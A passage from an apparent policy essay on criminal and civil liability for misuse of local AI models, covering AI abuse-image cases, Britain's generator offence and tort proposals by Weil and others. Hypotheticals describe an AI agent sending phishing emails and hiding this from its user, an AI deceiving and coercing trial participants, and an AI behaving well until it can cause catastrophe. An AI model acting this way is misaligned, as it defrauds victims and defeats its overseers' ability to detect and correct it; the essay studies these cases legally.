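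The trend looks less steep over a longer period. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The 2025 figure included 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385 percent according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). That percentage implies only 13 videos in 2024, so nearly all of that year's total of about 7,000 were still images. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, perhaps because offenders were turning to video, before rising again in 2026. Even so, analysts are finding still images at nearly twice the 2024 rate.

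The number of separate reports containing realistic AI material also rose to 491 in 2025, up from 193, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Children sent 420 reports of faked or altered images to a British removal service in 2026, already more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, so some of these images have identifiable victims.

The IWF counts the images its analysts see online, so its figures omit those that never leave the maker's computer, and one person can make thousands. The figures also don't show which model made each image, though research cited by Casper and colleagues suggests that altered open-weight models are the usual tool.

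### United States v. Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is the defendant in the leading American case, in which no jury has yet heard the evidence. The appeal court's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), sets out the government's account. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. The user had apparently sent abuse images to a minor's account and described making them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Police linked the user's account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he had installed the model on his laptop, added components that let it produce explicit images, and made hundreds of images of child abuse. According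 to a court filing reported by The Independent, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them abuse images.

Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. They concede that the images do not show any real child. Most other federal cases about AI-generated abuse images have involved altered pictures of real children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules that Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*.

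Anderegg argued that the Constitution protected him from the possession charge. The First Amendment does not generally protect *obscenity*, which is roughly sexual material that offends community standards and has no serious value. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his house, because the government has no business controlling what people read or watch alone at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court allowed states to ban possession of abuse images even at home, because they record the abuse of a real child and buyers create a market for more. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that did not involve real children. Congress replied in 2003 with a narrower ban that covers such images only if they are obscene, and prosecutors used this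 law against Anderegg.

In February 2025 a federal judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal. The government had argued that the case was about interstate commerce, since Anderegg had downloaded the model from the internet. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) rejected this argument because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make real victims harder to find. The Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002, and lower courts must follow it.

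The Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a stronger and more direct link between virtual images and the abuse of children, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing abuse images had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But the Commission had reported in 2012 that most research did not show that viewing such images caused people to commit sex offences when they had no other risk factors. Any act-based offence is justified by the act making harm more likely, which is clear for plague bacteria but still disputed for images of children who don't exist.

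Lee and one of the other two judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that the 2002 ruling predates convincing AI images, and that investigators now spend time looking for victims who do not exist. Offenders may also disguise photographs of real abuse as AI-generated. Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles* notes that the government could still take the case to the Supreme Court. It normally has 90 days to ask, so the deadline is 23 November 2026. For now, the appeals court's ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

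The decision protects possession, but Anderegg still faces trial for making and sending the images. A person who generates an image at home has also produced it, so if courts let prosecutors charge every such case as production, the protection for possession will have little effect. If courts instead extend *Stanley* to private production, American law will not be able to punish someone who makes wholly synthetic images and never shares them. The appeal court did not have to decide whether *Stanley* extends that far.

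*Stanley* expressly left governments free to ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods, so it does not protect anyone growing a pathogen at home. It also left open whether compelling reasons could justify banning possession of other recorded material, such as national-defence secrets. A government that wanted to ban keeping a weapon recipe, or the weights of a model that could write one, would probably rely on that exception. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, although an American appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

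### Britain's offence for image generators

British law already bans possession of realistic abuse images, even if no real child appears in them, and Clubic reports that French law does the same. Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 now also makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing for creating abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The Act defines "thing" to include programs, electronic information and services, so the offence covers a model's weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

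Defendants have a defence if they can prove that someone sent them the generator unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they did not know or have cause to suspect what it was. The law gives further defences to people working to prevent or investigate crime, to the intelligence agencies and to the communications regulator, Ofcom. Internet companies are exempt for passing data along, and for storing what users upload if they promptly remove any generator they learn about.

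Police cannot yet use the offence. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, says that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. The official text still listed section 72 as not in force in late July, although some press coverage describes the ban as if it already applied. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom. It also describes a new power for customs officers at the border to make people unlock their devices for inspection, with refusal a crime. This power allows searches of private machines, but only where travellers already expect to be searched.

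Much will depend on what counts as making or adapting something to create abuse images. A model trained on such images clearly qualifies, while an ordinary image model does not, even though someone might misuse it. Anderegg's alleged set-up is less clear-cut, because people also add explicit components to image models to make pictures of adults. A prosecutor might argue that his combination was an adaptation for abuse, but could rely on the images themselves anyway. The new offence is most useful when police find a specialised model but no images, or when someone is distributing such a model. A separate section of the same Act makes it an offence to create or supply tools that fake intimate images.

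### How these cases come to light

No official body seems to publish how many prosecutions over AI-generated images began with a report from an online platform. The table therefore lists three AI cases where it is publicly known how the case began, along with two other American cases in which companies' scanning played a part. These cases are not a representative sample.

| Case | Images | What started or advanced it |
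|---|---|---|
| Steven Anderegg, Wisconsin, 2023 | AI-generated, no real child | Instagram's owner reported his messages |
| Hugh Nelson, England, jailed for 18 years in 2024 | Made with AI from photographs of real children | He offered his services to an undercover officer in a chat room |
| Operation Cumberland, led by Denmark, 25 arrests announced in 2025 | AI-generated | Police arrested the man who ran a site selling the images, then identified its customers |
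| Adam Blocker, United States | Abuse images, AI not mentioned | Dropbox reported files he was storing |
| Peter Braun, Wisconsin | Abuse images, AI not mentioned | Scanning by Microsoft and Google |

A platform's report started one of the three AI cases, and scanning by companies played a part in three of the five cases overall. Online activity outside the home exposed every defendant, and nobody caught them by monitoring their computers, which supports the argument for penalties. But companies were monitoring their own services, and the offenders were exposed because they used those services or sought customers.

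Abuse-image enforcement relies heavily on such companies. NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports in 2024, nearly all from online platforms. American law obliges platforms to report abuse images they find but not to look for them. This matters in court because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own. Blocker argues that Dropbox's report amounted to a government search, because earlier decisions had treated NCMEC as a government body. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) describes the court as sceptical. If Blocker or a later defendant won, a lot of evidence could become unusable.

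Britain now requires some platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report the child sexual exploitation and abuse material they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. In the EU, the Internet Watch Foundation is campaigning to restore a lapsed exemption from privacy rules that had allowed companies to scan private messages voluntarily. In both places, enforcement against private conduct depends on political choices about what companies may or must look for.

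Scanning also works less well on new images. *United States of America v. Peter Braun*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes the usual method, *hash matching*. A program turns each file into a short string of characters and flags the file if its string matches that of a known abuse image. A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match, so platforms need other methods, such as software that detects abuse in new images, or reports from the people who receive them.

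These offenders can therefore use a local model to make images without sending prompts to any company, and the new images are not in the databases. Police can still catch those who trade, boast or approach children online, but the methods in the table cannot catch someone who does none of these things.

### Making it a crime to have a model

Some proposals would penalise people for having or importing a model, whatever they meant to do with it. The best known is the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. It would ban US imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Under the export-control penalties it applies, an individual who deliberately broke the ban would face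 up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill does not mention downloading, but someone who fetched Chinese weights from a foreign server would plausibly be importing them. It is less clear what would happen to someone who downloaded the same file from an American website or already had a copy. An import ban does not make existing copies illegal, and people can make unlimited copies from one that is already in the country.

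The test is also a poor guide to danger. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Hugging Face used one to defend itself in July 2026. The bill would treat that use as harshly as a criminal's, but it would not apply to an equally capable American model. Supporters could reply that the bill is about competition with China as much as misuse. It does make more sense as a trade measure than as a way to stop hacking or weapon-making, since it would mostly punish the wrong people.

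Gladstone AI, a consultancy hired by the US State Department, recommended in 2024 that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. This would affect far fewer people than a ban on possession, and they would be easier to find. Britain's image-generator offence also covers possession, but it avoids the worst problem with Hawley's approach because it depends on what the model was built to do. That test works because nobody has a legitimate private use for an abuse-image generator. A model that is good at finding security flaws has many legitimate uses, so a similar offence for hacking would have to depend on the owner's intentions, as section 3A already does.

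### What these offences cost

The earlier in someone's preparations the law applies, the more innocent people it can catch. In May 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham who was researching terrorism, because he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from an American government website. They held him for nearly a week without charge, and the force later paid him £20,000. Researchers who test local models for dangerous knowledge collect similar material, and their defence would depend on a jury accepting that they had a reasonable excuse.

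Possession laws can obstruct safety work. According to the British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, developers could not test whether their own models would produce abuse images, because making one would have been a crime. Parliament had to create an exception for testing. Bans on possession also affect people who obtained something while it was legal. England and Wales will ban possession of certain kinds of violent and incest-themed pornography from 6 November 2026, and The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026) reports that anyone who already has such files must delete them by then. A ban on a popular model would put far more people in that position, and many of them would never hear of the ban.

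When many people break a law, the police have to choose whom to pursue. If a million people kept a forbidden model and prosecutors brought 100 cases a year, each person's yearly risk would be one in 10,000. Even if a conviction cost them the equivalent of $200,000, the expected penalty would be $20 a year, which would deter few people who wanted the model. The 100 defendants would mostly be people the police already had some reason to investigate. That may be sensible when the reason is a suspected attack, but it is dangerous when the reason is their politics. Britain partly guards against this in terrorism cases by requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions or an equivalent official to consent before a section 58 prosecution can go ahead.

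Sometimes chance decides who comes under suspicion. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. Police noticed the laboratory equipment and bacteria he used in his art, and the FBI opened a bioterrorism investigation. The bacteria were harmless and a grand jury did not charge him under the weapons law, but prosecutors pursued him for fraud over how he had obtained them until a judge dismissed the case in 2008. Chance also exposed someone who had broken the law. In February 2008 Roger Bergendorff's cousin found vials of ricin, a deadly poison, in the Las Vegas motel room where Bergendorff had fallen seriously ill, and took them to the motel office. A judge sentenced Bergendorff to three and a half years in prison for having the poison and illegal weapons.

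Police find offences committed wholly in private through accidents like these, through informants, or while searching for something else. They have a few more chances to detect biological offences, because an offender needs materials and equipment, has to order some of them, and may fall ill. Someone who keeps a forbidden model on a laptop needs nothing more from anyone. British police already face this difficulty with the new pornography offences. UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, relaying a Guardian report, quotes a detective who expects compliance to be hard to monitor. It also quotes the head of her unit, who wants officers to concentrate on distributors. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, was worried about a false rumour that the new law lets the authorities monitor what people keep on their phones.

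## Can civil liability do what criminal penalties cannot?

Police rarely look for a crime that nobody has noticed, and prosecutors usually have to prove that the offender meant to do wrong. Civil liability begins with an injured person who wants compensation. In English-speaking countries, most such claims fall under *tort* law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. A claimant only has to show that their account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial, and carelessness can be enough. The claimant can sue the companies that supplied a tool as well as the person who used it, and a company is usually easier to find and better able to pay.

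### Who a victim could sue

A local model often passes through several hands before it harms anyone.

| Defendant | What the victim must prove | Where the claim tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user | That this person caused the harm, on purpose or carelessly | Nobody can identify them, or they have no money |
| The person who modified the model | That the change was careless or made misuse foreseeable, and that the modified copy did the damage | The modifier is anonymous, unpaid or abroad |
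| The site that distributed it | That the site knew, or should have known, of the danger and did nothing | The law often protects sites from liability for what users upload |
| The developer | That publishing the model was unreasonably risky, and that this model made the harm possible | There is no record of which model the culprit used, or the developer is abroad |

The liability of someone who modifies an AI model depends on what they changed. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly trains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis as a result may be able to sue the university, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would also hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. By the same reasoning, someone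 who strips out a model's safeguards and uploads the result might be liable for the misuse that follows. But thousands of altered models are already on Hugging Face, and many of the people who made them probably used pseudonyms and earned nothing.

Sites like Hugging Face are easy to find but hard to sue. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. No court seems to have decided whether this protection covers model weights. European law similarly protects hosting services until they learn that something they store is illegal.

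Ramakrishnan says the only tort that clearly applies to developers today is *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts hesitate to blame a supplier for a customer's crime. American courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have driving licences. They make exceptions for very dangerous things. The family of Robert Stevens, the first person to die in the 2001 anthrax attack, sued the US government over its security for anthrax. In that case, Florida's Supreme Court recognised in 2008 that someone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Publishing dangerous weights looks worse than losing them to a thief, because it gives them to everyone. However, publishing weights has benefits, unlike storing anthrax carelessly.

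Causation is probably a bigger obstacle. After a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which of several downloadable models the attacker used, whereas a company that hosts a model may have logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this difference rewards developers for making their models downloadable, which is the riskier form of release. Judges sometimes relax the rules of proof. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, to sue its manufacturers for damages in proportion to each company's market share, because nobody could tell which company had made each pill. A court could in theory divide liability between the developers of open-weight models in the same way. But the DES pills were interchangeable, while models differ widely in capability, and several of the largest shares would belong to Chinese companies.

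### Present law in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume some of this if the manufacturer withholds evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

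The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model is likely to be exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model. The law is less certain for a company that gives away a model's weights while selling access to the same model on its own servers. Its commercial motive is a reason to hold it liable, but the directive's preamble mainly treats free software as commercial when the supplier charges for it or collects personal data in return. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software if the developer publishes only the weights.

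Many of the harms people fear from local AI would fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, and loss of property or data that they do not use solely for work. A hospital shut down by ransomware couldn't claim. An injured patient perhaps could, but would have to persuade a court that a model was defective because it did what a criminal asked.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue people who were at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would be withdrawn because the Commission saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped little with local models, since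 the most useful evidence is usually on the user's own computer.

American courts haven't settled whether AI models are products. In 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide that the parties later settled. Even if other courts agree, product liability covers only sale or commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan concludes that it almost certainly doesn't apply to a developer who publishes weights without a commercial motive, though negligence law still does. He opposes extending product liability to free releases. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a small public app might have to pay for a flaw in the model.

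The most relevant new state law is California's Assembly Bill 316, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. It therefore covers people who modify open-weight models and people who run them at home, but claimants must still prove everything else. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither gives victims of a misused model a right to sue. Other recent state laws and bills mostly concern companion chatbots. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under rules similar to product liability.

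### When an agent does something nobody asked for

Civil liability has its clearest advantage over criminal law when nobody intended the harm. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities because that is the easiest way to make money, and it hides this from the user. The user has committed no crime, and the AI agent can't be prosecuted.

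Negligence law may not help the victims either. The user took reasonable care, so the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan also points out that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a person defrauded by a careless company's AI agent may have no claim.

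Weil, a law professor at Touro University, helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to cover cases like the phishing agent. The developer would have to pay if the victim proved that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and showed that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on a state of mind, such as intent to deceive. The court would presume that the AI had this state of mind if it would have inferred it in a person who did the same thing, but the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

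This could partly solve the problem of tracing a local model. An innocent user would want to keep the agent's records and hand them over, because they would show which model was running and that the user had not told it to steal. A criminal would delete the same records. But the victims would still get nothing if the developer was out of reach.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basis for these claims but make them easier to prove. If a model behaves in an obviously flawed way, a jury could infer from the behaviour alone that the developer was careless. He would also require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

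The law could also make the owner of the computer strictly liable. In many legal systems, people who keep wild animals must pay for the damage the animals do, however careful the keepers were. Strict liability would give owners of local agents a reason to withhold their bank details or to avoid leaving an agent running overnight. They might also face ruinous claims for a fault in the model that they had no way of finding. Much would depend on whether they could get insurance.

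### Weil's proposal

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that no court could make anyone pay for, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts might no longer exist. He pointed out in Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets. His main proposal is therefore to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens.

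He would start by applying strict liability to advanced AI, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. American courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can hurt people however careful everyone is. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes the same comparison. Courts have mostly applied this doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Under the most recent American restatement of tort law, an activity in common use doesn't count as abnormally dangerous, so the argument gets weaker as more developers publish capable models. Legislators could write a strict liability law without either limit. According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, the Legal Priorities Project recommended strict liability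 specifically for malicious use of open-source weights.

Weil argues that courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed standard safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can consider the broader question. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that drug companies can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and a British judge's remark that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if it creates a substantial risk. On this view, a jury could decide that publishing a model was negligent even if no known precaution would have made it safe.

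The more original part of Weil's proposal is to use *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose that each time a company releases a model, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 million per release, but the company would never pay for the catastrophe itself. Suppose also that one release in 100 causes a smaller accident that does $5 million of damage. If a court awards $1 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the company expects to pay 1 percent of that, or $10 million, per release. This equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, so the company has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk.

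Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for each claimant's share, S:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, $10 million in this example. C_P is the claimant's ordinary compensation, $5 million. C_T is the total compensation the company could expect to owe. When it released the model, a $5 million accident had a 1 percent chance of happening, so C_T is $50,000. Dividing C_P by C_T gives 100, so S is 100 times N, or $1 billion.

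The last fraction adjusts for how far precautions against the accident also protect against the catastrophe. E_P is an *elasticity*, which is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. E_A is the average elasticity across all the harms that victims can sue over. Suppose half of the expected compensation is for accidents in which the model deceived people, with an elasticity of 1, and half is for factual mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. If the two groups share $1 billion, the people the model deceived get about $833 million and those harmed by mistakes get about $167 million. The company therefore has most to gain from preventing accidents whose causes could also lead to a catastrophe.

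In Weil's other worked example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages. Weil does not divide the expected loss by the chance of the smaller accident that led to the lawsuit, so the awards are large enough only if an accident like this was almost certain. If it had a one-in-100 chance, the company would have expected to pay $20 million for a $2 billion risk. The awards would have to total $200 billion to match the risk, which few companies could pay.

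American law would currently block most such awards. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits how far they can exceed compensation. In 2003 it overturned an award 145 times the compensation, and the punitive damages in both examples above are 200 times the compensation. In 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Weil says that courts or legislators could drop the recklessness requirement, but the Supreme Court's limits come from the Constitution, so an ordinary statute could not remove them.

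### Other ways to charge for catastrophic risk

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version that he called "foom liability", after a slang term for an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control. He also wanted strict liability with extra damages, but he would set the damages by a fixed formula, (M + H) × F^k, where H is the harm, legislators choose M and F, and k is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. His list of eight signs includes self-improvement, deception and fighting the owner for control. If M is negligible, the damages for a $5 million harm with five warning signs would be $160 million when F is 2 and about $1.2 billion when F is 3.

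Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and counting warning signs is easier than estimating the probability of human extinction. Weil told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that Hanson's formula was fairly arbitrary. It gives every sign equal weight, and several are matters of degree. It also leaves out the probability and size of the catastrophe, so the company could pay far too much or far too little. Hanson's approach is probably better for today's courts, and Weil's would be better if anyone could estimate the risks well.

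Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. The government would promise to cover catastrophic losses in return for a fee based on each developer's risk. It would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Part of the money would go to safety research. A company with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss would pay about $10 million upfront, whether or not an accident ever happened. No one would have to sue or trace the harm to its source, but the government would have to put a price on the risk before seeing the model fail.

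Under *shared residual liability*, a scheme proposed in Lawfare, other frontier AI companies would pay whatever the responsible company could not. If a company with $5 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its competitors would owe $195 billion between them. They would have a strong reason to inspect each other's safety practices, and they understand the technology better than most regulators do. But this shared risk might also lead them to agree to keep new competitors out or to stop publishing weights. Victims would still have to show that a member company's model did the damage.

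### Objections and replies

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can make a company less careful than negligence liability would when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the calculations for his example, assuming that the company loses all its assets if a court finds it liable.

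| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Company's expected total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the company would choose the basic one. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would adopt it, because it would cost $50 million in total instead of $60 million. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would go back to the basic one, because $190 million is too much to pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. Negligence therefore does better than strict liability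 here, but it still doesn't lead the company to choose the comprehensive programme. Weil's punitive damages would help because the company would owe them after a smaller accident, when it could perhaps still pay.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Insurers lose money when they underestimate risks, so they would be more cautious than a developer who doesn't believe in catastrophic risk. A regulator could set the amount of cover instead of deciding whether to license a model. Weil told Filan that existing policies cover at most around $10 billion, which Filan estimated would be enough for about 1,000 deaths.

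Insurance suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. An insurer can refuse to renew the policy on a hosted model, and the company can then switch the model off. An insurer can do nothing about copies of an open-weight model that strangers keep for decades, so it would have to charge upfront for all future misuse or refuse to sell a policy. Kyle Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) that companies should bear the risk that remains after reasonable care only if they are well placed to reduce and insure it. The developer of an open-weight model can reduce the risk before publication but has little power over it afterwards.

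Weil concedes that his scheme doesn't work well if developers expect no smaller accidents before a catastrophe. An AI waiting for an opportunity to cause serious harm might behave perfectly until then. Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, although the elasticity adjustment is meant to discourage this. With local models, small accidents may also happen without anyone connecting them to the model. If a thousand people got dangerous laboratory advice from an open-weight model and all failed to make anything, nobody would have a claim.

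*Probabilities that nobody can measure.* The $1 billion award falls to $100 million if the jury thinks the chance of catastrophe was one in ten million, and rises to $10 billion if it thinks the chance was one in 100,000. Weil suggests that experts could estimate the chance that a model is capable of carrying out each catastrophic scenario, and then the chance that it would do so if it could. He doesn't think juries have to be precise, as long as their estimates are not systematically too high or too low. He also argues that regulators face the same uncertainty and have to act before anyone has seen the model fail.

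That is a good reply to people who want regulation instead, but the estimates depend on tests that developers have reasons not to run. A company that discovers a danger and publishes the model anyway creates evidence against itself, possibly enough for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks governing frontier AI through liability alone is partly perverse. He wants the government or independent experts to check developers' work before release.

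A developer that gives away its model's weights receives little of the benefit that other people get from them. Suppose a free model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits and $10 million in expected harm, while the developer would gain $1 million in reputation. Publishing the model would be good for society, but a developer liable for all the harm would keep it private. Weil argues that strict liability should apply anyway and that the government should subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could aim subsidies precisely enough. He prefers negligence because a court can weigh the benefits of publishing a model, such as its usefulness to people defending networks, against the dangers. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also warns against applying strict liability to all AI harms.

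### Free weights and a developer out of reach

The proposals differ most in what happens when the developer charges nothing and no domestic court can make it pay.

| Scheme | A company within reach publishes free weights | The developer is abroad, anonymous or penniless |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Works if the victim can show which model did the damage and that publishing it was careless | Leaves the user, the modifier or a business that built on the model |
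| Weil's punitive damages | Work if someone traces a smaller accident to the model | Have little effect, because nobody can collect them |
| Hanson's multiplier | Works on the same condition, with an easier calculation | Could apply to the AI's owner, up to what the owner can pay |
| Trout's indemnity | Works without a victim or a trace | Fails unless someone else pays the fee |
| Shared residual liability | Gives other companies a reason to object before publication | Works only if the developer belongs to the scheme |
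| Mandatory insurance | Works if an insurer will sell a policy | Would have to fall on users |

Fees and mandatory insurance suit openly released weights best, because they apply while the developer still controls the file. For foreign developers, Weil says a treaty under which countries enforced each other's judgments would help a great deal but may not be feasible, particularly between the United States and China. He also accepts that tort law can't deal with some effects of open release, and that governments may have to regulate such releases directly. For example, no court would hold the original developer liable if a published model helped foreign competitors catch up and the pressure led another company to release something unsafe.

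Governments can still put liability on businesses within their reach. Under the EU directive, a European company that sells a product containing a free Chinese model is liable for defects in the model. That gives the company a reason to test the model or choose a safer one, and perhaps to buy insurance, even if the Chinese developer never appears in court. Businesses can be found and made to pay, and their customers report problems, so this liability could cover a lot of ordinary harm.

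Hardly any of this applies to someone who downloads the same model at home. A government could require home users to buy insurance, as it does drivers, but it can enforce motor insurance because cars have number plates and use public roads. To enforce the same rule on everyone who runs a capable model at home, the government would first have to find out who they are.

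## What if the harm is too large for any penalty?

Penalties and damages do not prevent every offence. A country can tolerate that when each offence does limited harm, as most bombings do, but not when one could kill a million people. Nobody could repair that harm, and the country could not accept further attacks as a way of learning to prevent them. Punishment is also unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die, and the worst attack would leave no court to try anyone.

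Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out this objection at length before capable models could run on home computers. So did Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imaginary past in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality the materials are so hard to produce that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

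In that imaginary world, punishment would fail because of what Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm themselves. Their motives could include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. He supports deterring potential attackers, but says deterrence would be inadequate against a destructive enough technology "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". As with the attackers described earlier who expect to die, the expected penalty is close to zero however good the police are.

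How much failure a country can tolerate depends on how much harm one offender can do. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably escape destruction, although well-funded terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. He then imagines that a year's work by the same team could instead produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Civilisation would then probably end within a few years.

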